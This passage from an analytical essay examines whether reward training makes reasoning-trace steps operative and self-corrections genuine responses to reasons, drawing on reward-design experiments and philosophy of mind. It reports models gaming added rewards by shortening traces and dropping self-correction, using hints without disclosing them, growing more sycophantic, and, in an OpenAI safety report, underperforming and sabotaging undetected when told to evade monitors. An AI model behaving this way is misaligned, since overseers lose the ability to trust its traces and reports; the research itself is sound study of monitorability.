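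Rewarding only the final answer gives a model very little information about its steps when an attempt is long. Suppose a model jumps to an unrelated point on 10% of its steps. It has about a 73% chance of getting through three steps without a jump, but only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. After a jump, the model is equally likely to reach either end, so the reward no longer depends on whether its earlier steps were good. Short attempts give a much clearer signal, and what the model learns from them also applies to long ones.

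The theorem has restrictive assumptions. The model must already slightly prefer forward steps to backward ones, and only part of the network changes during training. The proof also excludes examples of medium difficulty, although the researchers' experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

The experiment tested the idea on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. All the test problems had a complexity of 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning a problem requires.

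| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Easy problems clearly helped, even when the training set contained no problems as hard as those in the test. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that training on hard problems alone completely failed to generalise, which is too strong, since the model solved more than half of them. Training on only very easy problems didn't work either. In a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables, a language-model judge classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the target and then calculating forwards.

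In the theoretical model, reward makes every written step operative but doesn't give the model any ability to correct one. The next point depends only on the arrows and the last point written, so if an experimenter changed the 6 in the trace to 8, the model would continue to 5 and then 7, the wrong answer. There is no arrow from 1 to 8, which is a good reason to reject the 8, but the model can't detect this because it doesn't use earlier points in the trace. Training also makes its backward steps rarer, since a direct walk along the chain never needs one.

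### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Developers could also reward dependence directly. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR, with equal weight, to the reward for a right answer. Adding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version of SR that removed paraphrases of the question, and this also improved.

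Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that a model can earn some of these rewards in unhelpful ways. They compared several additions to the outcome reward by training Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle, then testing it on new puzzles of those kinds and on five tasks it hadn't trained on.

| Addition to the outcome reward | Accuracy on the two training tasks | Accuracy on five unseen tasks |
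|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| None | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Changing the answer after a planted error | 34.5% | 43.0% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% |

Training with CIR left the model less accurate on the unseen tasks than it was before any training. CIR is high when the answer is hard to predict from an unfinished trace, so a model can raise it by leaving out useful information. The traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 31%.

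The reward for changing the answer after a planted error had a more troubling effect. A model that notices the error and corrects it keeps its original answer, so it loses the extra reward. After this training, 12% of traces contained self-correction phrases such as "wait" and "actually", compared with 18% under the outcome reward alone. In Countdown, the share of steps containing a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

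A reader might want the answer to depend on every written step, because the trace would then be a good guide to how the model reached it. But a model that responds to reasons should use sound steps and reject faulty ones, so rewarding it for depending on a step whether or not the step is sound works against self-correction.

Yu, Chen and colleagues propose to avoid this by changing only the order of the steps. Their score, Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs (CRoS), is

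> CRoS score = log-probability of the answer after the original trace − average log-probability of the answer after shuffled versions of the trace

Each trace has two shuffled versions whose order differs substantially from the original. Only attempts with the right answer can earn the extra reward, and the algorithm ranks these attempts against one another. With the extra reward, traces were 1,762 tokens long, nearly as long as with the outcome reward alone, and 54% of their steps were informative.

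CRoS gave the best accuracy on the unseen tasks, but its lead over SR was only 15 problems out of 500. The researchers calculate the score's probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A high score therefore shows that the order of the steps helps this earlier model predict the answer, but the model in training might still reach its answer another way. Some operative steps would also score poorly because their order doesn't matter. In the pencil trace, for example, the model could calculate 20 × 18 and 3 × 18 in either order.

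### Disclosing a hint

A trace can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about their work, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently left them out of their traces. Chen and colleagues also found that disclosure rose at first during outcome-based training, then levelled off while the model still didn't mention most of the hints it used.

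This pattern makes sense if reward favours steps only when they help. A model can adopt an answer from a hint without writing about the hint, and mentioning it wouldn't make the answer more likely to earn a reward. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning giving models an incentive to write faithful traces were "not very high".

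Yu, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 27 tasks, counting only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Gemma-3-4B acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of these cases before training, 18.8% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 34.0% after training with CRoS.

However, the model trained with CRoS followed hints more readily. Its score for sycophancy, a tendency to go along with suggestions, was 0.218, compared with 0.139 under the outcome reward alone. If these scores are the shares of answers that changed to match a hint, the model followed a hint without acknowledging it on roughly 14% of questions after CRoS training and 11% after ordinary outcome training. In that case, the trace was more likely to disclose any given influence after CRoS training, but there were also more undisclosed influences. The model also became less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer.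 The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its trace may write down an answer there when it should refuse, then repeat it in the final response.

### OpenAI's reports on recent traces

Developers of the largest models report on a related property, monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A trace can be operative but hard to monitor if the model leaves out facts a monitor needs.

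OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship model released in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card describes the overall change as a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform,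 and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and most of the findings come from tests in which it was told to evade monitors.

These results don't show that outcome-based training caused the decrease, because the two models may also differ in other ways. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern over Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, as HUGINN does. Several safety experts worried more that other companies would take the technique further than that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Looping reduces a model's need to write intermediate steps because it lets the model do more work before each token.

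The training may also not have been purely outcome-based. If a grader that helps set the reward can read the trace, a model can get a higher reward by making the trace look good, so developers who want to use traces for monitoring have a reason to hide them from graders. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, and it presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

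### When reward makes a step operative

Rewarding only the final answer can make written steps operative when the model can't reach the answer without them and writes useful steps often enough for training to reinforce them. The chain task meets both conditions when there are enough easy examples, and training then produces a trace in which each point depends on the one before it. On many of the Reasoning Gym tasks, Qwen2.5-3B could improve without useful steps and rarely wrote them, so its answers came to depend less on the trace. The maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues also fit this account, since they could find a path without a valid trace, and reinforcement learning improved their paths without making their traces valid.

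Whether a model needs its written steps depends on the model as well as the task. A small model might have to work through 23 × 18 in writing, while a larger one can produce 414 immediately. The same steps would then be operative in the small model's trace and decorative in the larger one's. As models improve, we should expect steps on familiar problems to become decorative unless developers reward something besides the answer.

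The steps that Jia and Mu altered in Gemma-2-9B's solutions also misled the model more often on tasks where it was less accurate to begin with. Before any alteration, it correctly answered 86.5% of school word problems, 74.8% of questions in a broad test of knowledge, and 57.9% of a set of hard puzzles. The rate of wrong answers after an altered step was lowest on the word problems, 22.3% on the knowledge test, and highest on the puzzles. Within the knowledge test, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, even though every question has the same four-option format.

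This supports the idea that models rely more on their traces when a task is hard for them, but the last figure could also have another explanation. Many questions about global facts require recall and leave little to work out step by step. A model that doesn't know the answer may accept a false statement in its trace because it has nothing better to go on. It can then depend on a planted step even though the question didn't require any steps. Jia and Mu also didn't compare models before and after training with reward, so their results don't show that reward produced the dependence.

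For self-correction, the condition applies to each passage, not just to the whole trace. Suppose a model needs to write out a long calculation and makes an early error that carries through every later line. The attempt will fail unless the model corrects the error, so reward will favour the correction. But if the model can recover the right number from the question, it may succeed whether or not it writes "Wait". It may also succeed without a fourth check on a correct result, even if it couldn't have solved the problem without the rest of its trace.

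## Whether a learned habit can also be a response to reasons

If training completely explains a model's self-corrections, reasons may seem to play no part in them. The model learned the words from text that people wrote, and reward changed how often it used them. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an attempt to discredit something by explaining where it came from.

### The debunking argument

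Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model learned the words of its self-corrections from text that people wrote.
2. Training kept those words because attempts that contained them tended to earn reward.
3. If a system learned a habit by imitation and kept it because of reward, the habit doesn't express sensitivity to reasons.
4. So the model's self-corrections don't express sensitivity to reasons.

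The first premise is well supported, since V3-Base wrote "Wait" before DeepSeek gave it any reasoning training. The second premise is roughly right, although reward can also leave a useless "Wait" in place without favouring it.

The third premise fails because it would imply that most of what people learn at school is not a response to reasons. Pupils learn to check their sums by copying teachers, for example, and keep doing it because it gets them better marks.

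The origin of a belief or habit discredits it only if that origin would have produced it whatever the facts were. If you learn that a pill made you believe it's raining, and that it would have done so in any weather, you should stop trusting the belief. If you believe it's raining because you looked out of the window, your belief also has a causal explanation, but that explanation includes the rain. The debunker therefore needs a different third premise, that training would have produced the same habit even if corrections had not been correlated with real errors.

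*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-sounding passages in reasoning traces may imitate cultural routines in the training text, and that any match with real reasoning may be accidental.

Some evidence counts against the new premise. When Li and colleagues shuffled the steps in their training traces, so that corrections no longer followed the errors they corrected, the model trained on those traces began nearly every response with a phrase such as "Wait". So the link between corrections and the text before them affects what a model learns by imitation, though the model may learn only a superficial version of that link. For learning from reward, we need an account of how training could make an error help explain the model's behaviour.

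### Dretske on what learning can explain

Fred Dretske offered such an account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) illustrates the difference with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor. In Dretske's view, what a state represents can be a structuring cause of behaviour even when a purely biological event triggers that behaviour.

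Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the account as three conditions on a system's behaviour:

- An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state is correlated with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that what it represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

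In the pencil trace, the internal state would be a pattern of activations that occurs after "3 × 18 = 44". The pattern would have to indicate that a written step doesn't follow from what precedes it. The behaviour would be writing a correction. Revising in that state has to lead to more right answers because the state tends to occur after faulty steps, but the reward doesn't have to depend on the step itself.

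How strongly reward selects for this depends on how much a needless revision lowers the reward. In this invented example, a tenth of all steps are faulty, and revising a faulty step raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points. The table shows the average gain from revising whenever the model is in a given state.

| State that sets off a revision | A needless revision costs 2 points | A needless revision costs 10 points |
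|---|---|---|
| Goes with errors (60% of the steps it marks are faulty) | +29.2 | +26.0 |
| Has no connection with errors (10% are faulty) | +3.2 | −4.0 |

When needless revisions lower the reward only slightly, training reinforces revising even in a state unrelated to errors. The habit would then have formed in any case, as the debunker claims, although the state that goes with errors would still be much more strongly connected to revising. When needless revisions lower the reward a lot, only a state that goes with errors becomes connected to revising. The new third premise is then false, because the errors are part of the explanation of the habit.

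Dretske's account has well-known critics. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that combining correlation with function, as Dretske does, fails to produce representation. Another difficulty, important for self-correction, is that a state usually correlates with several things at once. If unsupported steps in training always conflicted with the right answer too, we can't tell from the history of learning whether the state means "this doesn't follow" or "this will come out wrong", so we can't use that history to separate support-driven revision from answer-driven revision.

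### Right answers and good support

Outcome-based training gives full reward to a trace whose errors cancel out. For example, a trace computing 23 × 18 might state that 20 × 18 = 350 and 3 × 18 = 64, then add them to get the correct answer, 414. Correcting both products would not increase the reward. One might object that reward therefore can't select for sensitivity to whether a step is supported.

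Biologists face a similar question about hearts. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, and a heart helps by pumping blood. On a mainstream view that Butlin adopts, the heart's function is to pump because pumping caused hearts to persist. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in extending this view to learning from feedback. A circuit in a model could have persisted because it caught unsupported steps, and catching them would then be its function, even though the reward was for something else. Such a circuit should mark both 350 and 64 as wrong, although no reward depended on doing so.

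This reply shows that reward for right answers could select for sensitivity to whether a step is supported. Whether it did depends on which problems the model trained on. If the model could usually predict the total, comparing its steps with that total would have earned as much reward as checking each product. On long derivations with answers it couldn't predict, it would have needed some way to detect bad steps by examining the steps themselves. A model trained on both kinds of problem may have learned both methods.

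### Butlin on reinforcement learning and agency

Dretske's conditions are easy to meet. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. During training, certain patterns of activity in the network come to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects those patterns to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Dretske's account would therefore make AlexNet an agent, although it doesn't pursue any goal. Dretske wrote in 1993 that artificial intelligence was impossible, because real intelligence has to be acquired through learning and nothing artificial could acquire it that way. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks.

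Butlin also requires that learning be sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it contributes to later success, for example by leading to a situation where a large reward is available. AlexNet's training can't be sensitive to instrumental value because labelling one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action usually changes the situation the system faces next, and the system learns which actions lead to reward over a whole episode.

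The word "Wait" fits this description well. The model gets no direct reward for writing it, but the word becomes part of the model's input and changes what the model is likely to write next. Butlin denies that models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs during that training. This objection doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on whole attempts, where the model's outputs do affect its later inputs.

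It is unclear what to count as a single output. If it is the entire response, training looks like a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and its choices don't change the situation. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. But each token changes the input for the next one, so treating each token as an output seems more accurate. Butlin also counts Monte Carlo control, a simple method that learns only from the total reward following each choice, as sufficient for agency. GRPO similarly gives every token credit from one final reward.

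Kambhampati and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's method is close to supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of the model's own attempts, because it shares the reward equally among tokens. Even if they are right, each attempt succeeded or failed partly because of what its earlier tokens led the model to write next, so the instrumental value of those tokens still influenced the training.

Distilled models are a harder case. Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner would do, and concludes that the copy isn't an agent because its learning was never sensitive to instrumental value. The R1-Distill models, used in many of the experiments above, learned from R1's traces in this way. On Butlin's view, R1 could be acting when it writes "Wait", while a distilled model that writes the same trace is not.

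That may be the right result for agency, but it's an odd one for self-correction. If both models replace 44 because 3 × 18 is 54, it shouldn't matter which of them learned to do so through reward. Butlin's standard is for actions in pursuit of a goal, and a system might respond to a reason for changing a number without meeting it. The distilled model can still satisfy Dretske's conditions, as long as R1's corrections usually came after errors.

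Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, thinks that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead before acting are capable of something we can reasonably call action for reasons. A trace in which a reasoning model tries two approaches and picks the better one resembles this kind of search. But the resemblance is in the text, so it is evidence of action for reasons only if the choice depends on the written comparison.

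### Self-repair in human speech

People also mark their corrections with stock phrases. In *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech* (1983), Willem Levelt analysed 959 self-repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. A typical repair might run, "Then you go left to the blue, uh, the yellow dot." The speaker stops, often says something like "uh" or "I mean", and then gives the replacement.

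Speakers learn these phrases from other people, and the phrases differ between languages. But Levelt found that speakers' use of them matched the problem quite closely. Speakers stopped soon after they detected a problem, though they tended to finish a word if it was correct. They used different phrases for outright errors and for words that were merely unsuitable, and preferred "uh" when they had caught the problem quickly. An error can therefore trigger a conventional phrase that the speaker learned from others, which the original third premise denies.

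Researchers could look for the same pattern in models by planting several kinds of error and recording which marker the model writes. The comparison with Levelt's speakers would fail if the model wrote "Wait" as often after a sound step as after an error, or if its choice of marker didn't depend on the kind of error. Even a good match wouldn't show what the model had detected. People also say "uh" when searching for a word, so the sound alone doesn't prove that they noticed a mistake.

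Speech repair is also an imperfect comparison for checking reasoning. A speaker who says "blue" already knows that the dot is yellow, and only has to notice that she said the wrong word. Her task is closer to a model's comparing its total with an answer it already expects than to checking whether a step follows. Levelt's speakers show that a learned phrase can be a response to an error, but they don't show that it can be a response to a step's lack of support.

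People also monitor their own speech unevenly. Levelt found that speakers were better at detecting trouble towards the end of a phrase. Similarly, if a model is better at catching errors in some positions than in others, that isn't enough to show that it never responds to them.

### What people say about their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

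Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Many then quickly thought of turning a cord into a pendulum, but most of them didn't mention his hint when they explained how they solved the problem.

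The shoppers gave plausible reasons for a choice that depended on something irrelevant, while Maier's subjects made good use of a clue they didn't report. People's explanations can therefore be a poor guide to how well they responded to reasons, and the same could be true of the explanations that models write for their corrections.

Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation gave explanations similar to those of the people in it, so they thought that people explain themselves using shared ideas about what usually causes what. Language models learn from text that contains these ideas, so we should expect a model to write plausible reasons for its revisions whether or not it has access to what caused them. We should therefore give the plausibility of those reasons even less weight than we would in a person.

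However, Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were explaining choices they had already made. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this research to make the point that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a decision, and they distinguish such explanations from the unedited tokens of a trace. A shopper's explanation couldn't change which pair of stockings she had picked, but a sentence in a trace can affect everything that follows, even if it is wrong about what caused a revision.

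### The dispute over calling traces reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling intermediate tokens thoughts. They argue that when a person says "aha", the word can mark a sudden change in the person's internal state, but that a model has no such state, because the only difference at its next step is one more token in its input.

They are right that the model carries nothing forward except what it can compute from the text. But an error in the text can change the activations the model computes from it. The Countdown model, for instance, had different activations depending on whether it had just found a solution, and changing those activations changed its verdict. That kind of state is enough for Dretske's account.

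Their practical worry doesn't depend on this point. In one experiment they describe, people who couldn't check a model's answers for themselves were more likely to accept them, right or wrong, when they saw the model's traces or summaries of the traces than when they saw the answers alone. In another, distilled models reached higher accuracy from R1's long traces than from other traces, although people rated R1's traces the least interpretable. So even if some self-corrections are responses to reasons, a user reading a trace has no reliable way to pick them out.

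Kambhampati and colleagues also report fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on questions that could be broken into checkable parts. Models trained on correct traces often gave a right answer after an incorrect trace. Training on incorrect traces paired with right answers led to better results than training on correct traces. These findings extend the pattern from the swapped maze traces to pretrained models, but they concern whether whole traces are correct and don't show what triggers a correction within one.

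As an alternative, they propose thinking of intermediate tokens as additions to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself:

> probability of solving the task with the added text > probability of solving it without the added text

The added text doesn't need to make sense to a reader, so a word can help even if its meaning plays no role. This is compatible with an explanation in terms of reasons, because the model still has to produce the right addition at the right time. If "Wait" improves its chances mainly after an error, and the model writes it mainly after errors, something in the model must correlate with errors. Kambhampati and colleagues say their criticism doesn't apply to research into how the tokens help the model.

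Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the negative evidence as out of date. Apple researchers had found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that these results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to repeat the experiments. The essay gives no data for this claim, but capabilities have changed so quickly that it is a reasonable challenge to any result about accuracy in older models.

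It is a weaker reply to the studies of traces. A newer model might solve every puzzle in Apple's set and still write steps that don't affect its answers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts in the same essay that reasoning models work but holds that their text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them. She wants "the right answer for the right reason" because that would let people trust these systems outside mathematics and coding, where nobody can simply check the result.

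Gottlieb and colleagues think that models at most form associations, and they base this view on how people change models' behaviour. They compare further pre-training to extinction, in which an animal stops salivating at a bell once food no longer follows it. If a model always completes "sleep" with "furiously", enough ordinary text will break the link. They compare fine-tuning with human ratings to counterconditioning, in which an unpleasant result discourages a response. Extinction and counterconditioning both work on associations.

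A prompt seems to be an exception, because it can give a model a consideration without retraining. One reply is that a consideration can only be someone's reason for acting if that person believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, would be stored in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation. But the parameters don't change while the model is writing a trace either, so this argument would also mean that almost no self-correction in a trace is a response to reasons.

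That conclusion seems too strong. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to form a lasting belief that 3 × 18 isn't 44, but can still see the mistake on the page and correct it. The correction depends on a momentary judgement, and Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count such judgements as thoughts. Temporary activations could play the same role in a model. In comparing training with conditioning, they also infer how a habit works from how it changes, the same inference that failed in the debunking argument. A child who learns long division through praise, for example, may still be following its rules.

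By contrast, Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, considers it obvious that language models make inferences, by which he means only that they regularly draw reasonably good conclusions across many subjects and don't just repeat memorised text. When he asked GPT-4o about a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it worked out which way the table would tilt and the roll would move. Even repeating a memorised passage, he argues, usually requires working out which passage suits the question. But he also says that models are notably limited at careful mathematics and at following long arguments, which is where most self-corrections in traces occur.

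Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, credits current reasoning models with weak responsiveness to reasons. If she uses the term as Fischer and Ravizza do, a model could meet that standard by correcting a single planted error for the right reason, even if it missed almost every other error or constantly revised sound steps. She also argues, more usefully here, that people who dismiss models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism the model developed to meet it.

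### What treating something as a reason adds

Even if a model scores well on discrimination after researchers have controlled for every cue they can think of, someone could still say that it only detects errors, as a reliable smoke alarm detects smoke, and doesn't treat them as reasons.

A person who smells smoke can use that information more flexibly than a smoke alarm, which can only make a noise. The person might check the oven, open a window or call the fire brigade, but will do none of these if they learn that a neighbour is having a barbecue. If treating a fact as a reason means being able to use it flexibly like this, researchers can test for it. A model that corrects its answer to 3 × 18 from 44 to 54 should also correct the total, use the right product if it needs 3 × 180 later in the problem, and withdraw the correction if it learns that the problem is in base 20.

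Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a way to measure part of this. If two inputs are logically equivalent, a model should give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next:

> distance(probabilities after the original text, probabilities after the reworded text) ≤ ε

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest value the researcher allows. Højer defines the distance over every possible next token. In the simpler case of two outcomes, revising and not revising, it is the difference between the revision rates for the two wordings. If a model revises "3 × 18 = 44" in 60% of runs and "three eighteens make forty-four" in 45%, the distance is 0.15.

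Researchers should also make changes that remove the reason and check that the model's behaviour changes, because a model that revised every step would score a perfect 0 on this test. If the model being tested revised the same line in only 5% of runs when the problem was in base 20, the distance would be 0.55. A model that treats the error as a reason should have a small distance for rewordings and a large one for changes that remove the reason.

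Højer thinks such tests would show only how stable a model's outputs are, because training rewards likely text and nothing in it enforces logic. This is partly another argument from origins. He also describes language models as Markov processes, meaning that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current input. But we can't use this description to tell which systems reason, because it would also fit a perfect reasoner with limited memory, whose next thought would depend only on its current state.

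No finite set of behavioural tests can rule out every alternative explanation. In principle, a huge table listing a suitable continuation for every possible trace would pass them all without working anything out. Researchers can rule out such a table for an actual model by inspecting its internals, and they can intervene on its activations to help distinguish a general check from a collection of special cases.

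Some philosophers, such as Boghossian and Burge, will want more than flexible use of the right kind of mechanism. Experiments can test for any further requirement that affects what a model does or how it does it. But if two models could be the same in both respects while only one met the requirement, self-correction in a trace could not be evidence that a model meets it or fails it.
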